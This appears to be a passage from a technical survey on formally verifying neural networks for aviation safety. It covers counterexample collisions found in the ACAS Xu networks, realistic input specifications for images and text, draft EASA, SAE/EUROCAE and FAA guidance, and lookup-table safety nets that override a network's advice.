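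The real system has to handle far more than these models cover. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares the open-source models with the published ACAS X standards. The standards cover speeds from 0 to about 1,013 feet per second for each aircraft, whereas HorizontalCAS fixes the speeds. The standards also combine vertical and horizontal advice, which neither model does.

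### Collisions in the original ACAS Xu networks

The 45 original ACAS Xu networks are among the field's most popular benchmarks, but most research on them concerns single decisions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved ten complete encounters safe, including a head-on approach and several tail chases. Each proof covers only one starting speed for each aircraft and starting positions within an area of at most 10,000 by 400 feet. The proofs use only the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude.

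Two members of that team then searched the full range of speeds and directions, and found collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) work backwards from the possible collisions, which they divide into 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then run the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states to see whether the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision. They repeat this until no earlier state fits or they reach an ordinary encounter that begins outside the system's range. They then replay any such encounter without the rounding to check whether the collision is real.

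The search usually found a real collision within a minute, even though the model has perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a robustness check around one would not include the other.

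Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two situations. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when one was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude. In the second situation, a single batch would most likely contain no collisions.

Bak and Tran also proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, close to the speed of sound. The proof applies to a modified system that rounds the network's inputs, and it rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time. The one-second interval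 doesn't affect the collisions they found, because a single unsafe moment is enough to show that a system is unsafe.

### Realistic regions for images and text

Most image specifications let every pixel change by up to ε, because verifiers handle the resulting boxes well. Few real disturbances look like this. If a camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of a white digit turn from black to white. That is a change of 1, while typical MNIST regions allow at most 0.3, so the shifted image lies outside the box. The box is full of faint noise patterns that no camera would produce.

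Some real disturbances are easy to specify. If brighter light adds the same amount t to every pixel, the analyst can give the network a new first layer that computes the image from t. The verifier then has t as its only input, and t can be much larger than the usual ε. Rain, dirt on the lens or a new viewing angle have no such simple formula.

A generator, which is a network trained to produce realistic images, can stand in for the missing formula. Kaulen and colleagues describe two test sets that use one. In the first, the generator draws the road ahead with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four more inputs vary the surroundings. In the second, it draws the view from a taxiing aircraft's camera, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two inputs that vary the surroundings. The analyst joins the generator to the network under test and verifies both as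 one network. The input region then has a physical meaning, but the proof covers only the images the generator draws, which may differ from those a real camera takes.

Realistic input regions are hard to define even when the inputs are physical quantities. Kaulen and colleagues also include networks that plan the output of power stations. The networks' developers vary the electrical load around a known case and acknowledge that these variations do not exactly follow physical laws.

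The verification contest's safeNLP test set uses boxes in a 30-dimensional space of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. Most points in such a box probably don't correspond to any sentence. Even if the embeddings of real paraphrases filled the largest ball that fits in a 30-dimensional cube, they would occupy only about 2 × 10^(−14) of its volume. Some of the counterexamples that verifiers find may therefore be points that no sentence produces. A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, because sentences with nearby embeddings don't always have similar meanings. A proof would then guarantee the wrong label for that sentence. DeepSafe has the same problem with inputs whose true label is unknown.

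### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation authorities treat formal verification as one possible source of evidence about a network's behaviour, and they are still writing the rules on how much it counts. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers in its concept paper for limits on how far performance may drop on new data, verification against stated requirements, and evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its intended operating conditions. Proofs can contribute to the last two. Christensen and colleagues also cite a review of certification methods which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

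Much of this material is still provisional:

- EASA has published Issue 2 of the concept paper, which gives guidance for systems that assist people or work together with them. A proposed third issue extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, as EASA explains.
- A separate EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the individual fields of aviation. In a conference paper for September 2026, EASA (2026) still referred to the concept paper's third issue as proposed.
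- The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE lists supporting documents that are due only in mid-2027.
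- The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which Christensen and colleagues class as initial guidance.

Existing software rules set levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Researchers have shown that selected networks, such as one that reads runway signs, can meet the conventional process up to level C. A collision-avoidance system would probably need a higher level because its wrong advice could be catastrophic, and Christensen and colleagues consider the standard methods insufficient for that level.

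Manufacturers are preparing for such reviews. The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the verification contest predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. The company's specifications require the prediction to stay stable when sensor readings change, to move in the right direction as those readings rise or fall, and to lie within an expected range under given conditions. The company calls such checks a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions.

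The most direct use of proofs in a design is the safety net, which pairs a network with a small lookup table. In an earlier study that Christensen and colleagues describe, the developers divided the input space of a reduced, fixed-speed version of ACAS Xu into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that the network gives the same advice as the original full-size table, using the fast verifier DeepPoly first and exact verifiers for the cases it could not decide. Wherever the proof failed, they stored the original table's entries, which override the network during flight, so the advice stays correct but the system takes some extra memory.

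Christensen and colleagues replace the proofs with a check of every grid point in the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables, and they store the points where their networks are wrong. The best designs store at most 3% of the points, and for HorizontalCAS the result is almost a thousand times smaller than the full table. The guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas the earlier proofs covered whole boxes. In both approaches, "correct" means that the advice agrees with the original table, so the developers need separate evidence that following the table keeps aircraft apart.
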